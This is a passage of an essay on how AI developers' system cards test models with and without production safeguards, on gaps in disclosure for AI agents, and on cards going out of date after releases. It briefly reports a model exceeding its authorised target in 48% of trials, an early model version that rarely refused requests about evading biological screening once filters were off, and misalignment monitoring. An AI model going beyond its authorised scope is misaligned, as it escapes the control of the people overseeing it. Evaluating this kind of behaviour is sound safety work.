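OpenAI drew somewhat more on records of real use. It tested the model on cases where users had flagged an answer, and it forecast misbehaviour with a simulation based on its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. These two parts take up about six of the 67 pages before the chapter on severe risks. This share isn't directly comparable with the 3% for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's total includes severe risks and general abilities.

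OpenAI reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as a model called Sol. The simulation is closer to real work than an invented test, but its tasks came from employees of an AI company, who probably use a coding agent differently from most customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish some results for models without the safeguards in their products. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test based on an incident involving the website Hugging Face. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48% applies to Sol without production safeguards, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the original incident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without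 the extra safeguards in Anthropic's products, the model refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested. Neither result shows how often a customer's product would do something harmful.

Outside testers found a good reason to test models both with and without safeguards. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, describes tests of several versions of one model in October and November 2026. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request in one test about evading biological screening. But when OpenAI switched off the separate filters, an early version rarely refused.

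SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test even without the filters. Testing only the complete product would have missed the problem because the filters hid it, while testing only the model would have made the product look more dangerous than it was. With both results, OpenAI could fix the model's refusals before it had to rely on them.

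### Why developers concentrate on the model

The developer of a general-purpose model can't know every product that others will build with it. Barrett and colleagues point out that many sectors may use such a model at once, so one weakness could cause failures in several of them together. No single customer would notice this pattern from its own assessment. Customers would also waste effort if each had to repeat the same tests.

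The most severe risks also depend heavily on what a model can do. If a model lacks the knowledge to help develop a weapon, a badly designed product won't give it that knowledge. OpenAI therefore rates its models by capability. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the related GPT-6.2 Sol "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, but rated only Astra "High" for the ability to improve AI. Testing models without safeguards is useful here because safeguards can fail.

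These reasons are much weaker for the developers' own products. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and Anthropic runs claude.ai, so they know the model's instructions and tools and what users complain about. The reasons are also weaker for everyday harm. Both companies' cards include scores on HealthBench, a set of tests on health questions. In the Oxford trial, models did well on medical questions by themselves, but the people using them did not.

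Even some severe risks, such as AI greatly speeding up AI research, depend on more than the model's abilities. METR (2026) contributed an outside evaluation to the Mythos 5.2 card, using an early version of the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. It refers readers to a separate assessment for a broader view of how far Anthropic has automated its research. METR had much more internal information for that assessment.

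According to Mowshowitz, that assessment estimated that AI had made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Mowshowitz therefore disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's threshold for this risk. A test score can't settle the disagreement, because the speed of research also depends on how Anthropic's staff divide work with the model and what else slows them down.

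### A long model card with a report on safeguards

Parts of these cards assess the system, if "the system" means the model and its software. Anthropic and OpenAI both test filters and assembled agents, and their results include interactions that the model's own scores would not reveal. If the system also includes users, customers and institutions, the Fable 5.1 card is mostly a long model card. It contains far more evidence about the model than would fit in the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, but a hospital would still have to find out what happens when the model is used on its wards.

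Anthropic reasons about the wider system mostly outside its system cards. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and covers the company's internal monitoring, code reviews and protection of the model's parameters. The Fable 5.1 system card updates this argument in about three pages.

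The report is mainly about Anthropic's own use of its models. The claim that the company can probably limit catastrophic harm has four parts, and only one, about a page long, concerns use by outsiders. The report assesses risk at the system level for one unusual deployer, and other organisations can't simply adopt its conclusions because they don't have Anthropic's monitoring or staff.

Length can also make a card less useful. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) skips many items that a card has to include in case something goes wrong but that look as expected. A specialist who reads every card can skip these items, but a buyer at a city hall has no earlier cards to compare with and may find it hard to pick out the few surprising results.

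### Products without a card

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), examines products instead of models. It covers 30 AI agents, such as tools that write code or operate a web browser. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the index found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself.

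The index measures only what companies publish, so some companies may have run good tests and kept the results private. Many of these agents also run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that has its own card, but the agent's maker decides which tools and permissions to add. An agent that can send emails or spend money can do harm that the same model could not do in a chat window.

One of the four exceptions is OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* from July 2025. ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and connect to a user's files on services such as Google Drive. The card describes these parts and has a section on measures against the risks specific to the product. OpenAI also limits the agent's network access when it runs code. The card comes closer to a real system card than most documents with that name, although it can't cover what each user connects to the agent.

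Developers have released some models before publishing a card, or without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental, but the public could already use it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card, and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

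OpenAI's explanation makes sense if a card is meant to report severe risks, since a less capable model adds little to those. It is less convincing if a card is meant to help customers, who may use an ordinary model for a sensitive purpose. When a card is published late, early customers have to choose the model without seeing the test results, even though the developer may have finished all its tests in time.

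### When the system changes after release

A developer can change the model, the instructions, the tools or the safeguards after publishing a card. Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 two days after its release in June 2026, because it had replaced its safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models with one that passes the request to an Opus model. According to the changelog, Anthropic also removed a footnote and updated a passage on model welfare, because both applied only to the old safeguard.

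The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists corrections to the document rather than changes to the system. One correction removed a quotation that came from another model. A reader who sees a new date on a card therefore has to check whether the system changed or only the text.

OpenAI often describes changes to a model in a separate document. On 3 October 2025 it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 24 days later, reported that the update had reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. The addendum is useful evidence about a change to a live product, but until it came out, people were using a model that the published card didn't describe.

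Additions of this kind can accumulate quickly. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, about updated versions of two models; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, about GPT-6.1 Terra; and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, about a model for the life sciences. Some updates also rely on older documents. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, about GPT-5.2, refers readers to two earlier cards for most of its approach to safety. This avoids repetition, but a customer has to read all three documents to understand the product.

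A model card can remain accurate while the product changes. In July 2026, according to paddo, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent after being unavailable for a time. An outside tester found that the parameters had not changed, but a filter was passing the hardest tasks to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Developers could state which test results depend on which part of a system, so that readers can tell which results still apply after a part changes. If Anthropic rewrites claude.ai's instructions, for example, it should repeat the tests of harmful requests on that website, but the model's chemistry scores would still apply. Customers could do the same for the parts they control, so that a company that gives its agent access to email would know which of its own tests to repeat, even though the developer has changed nothing.
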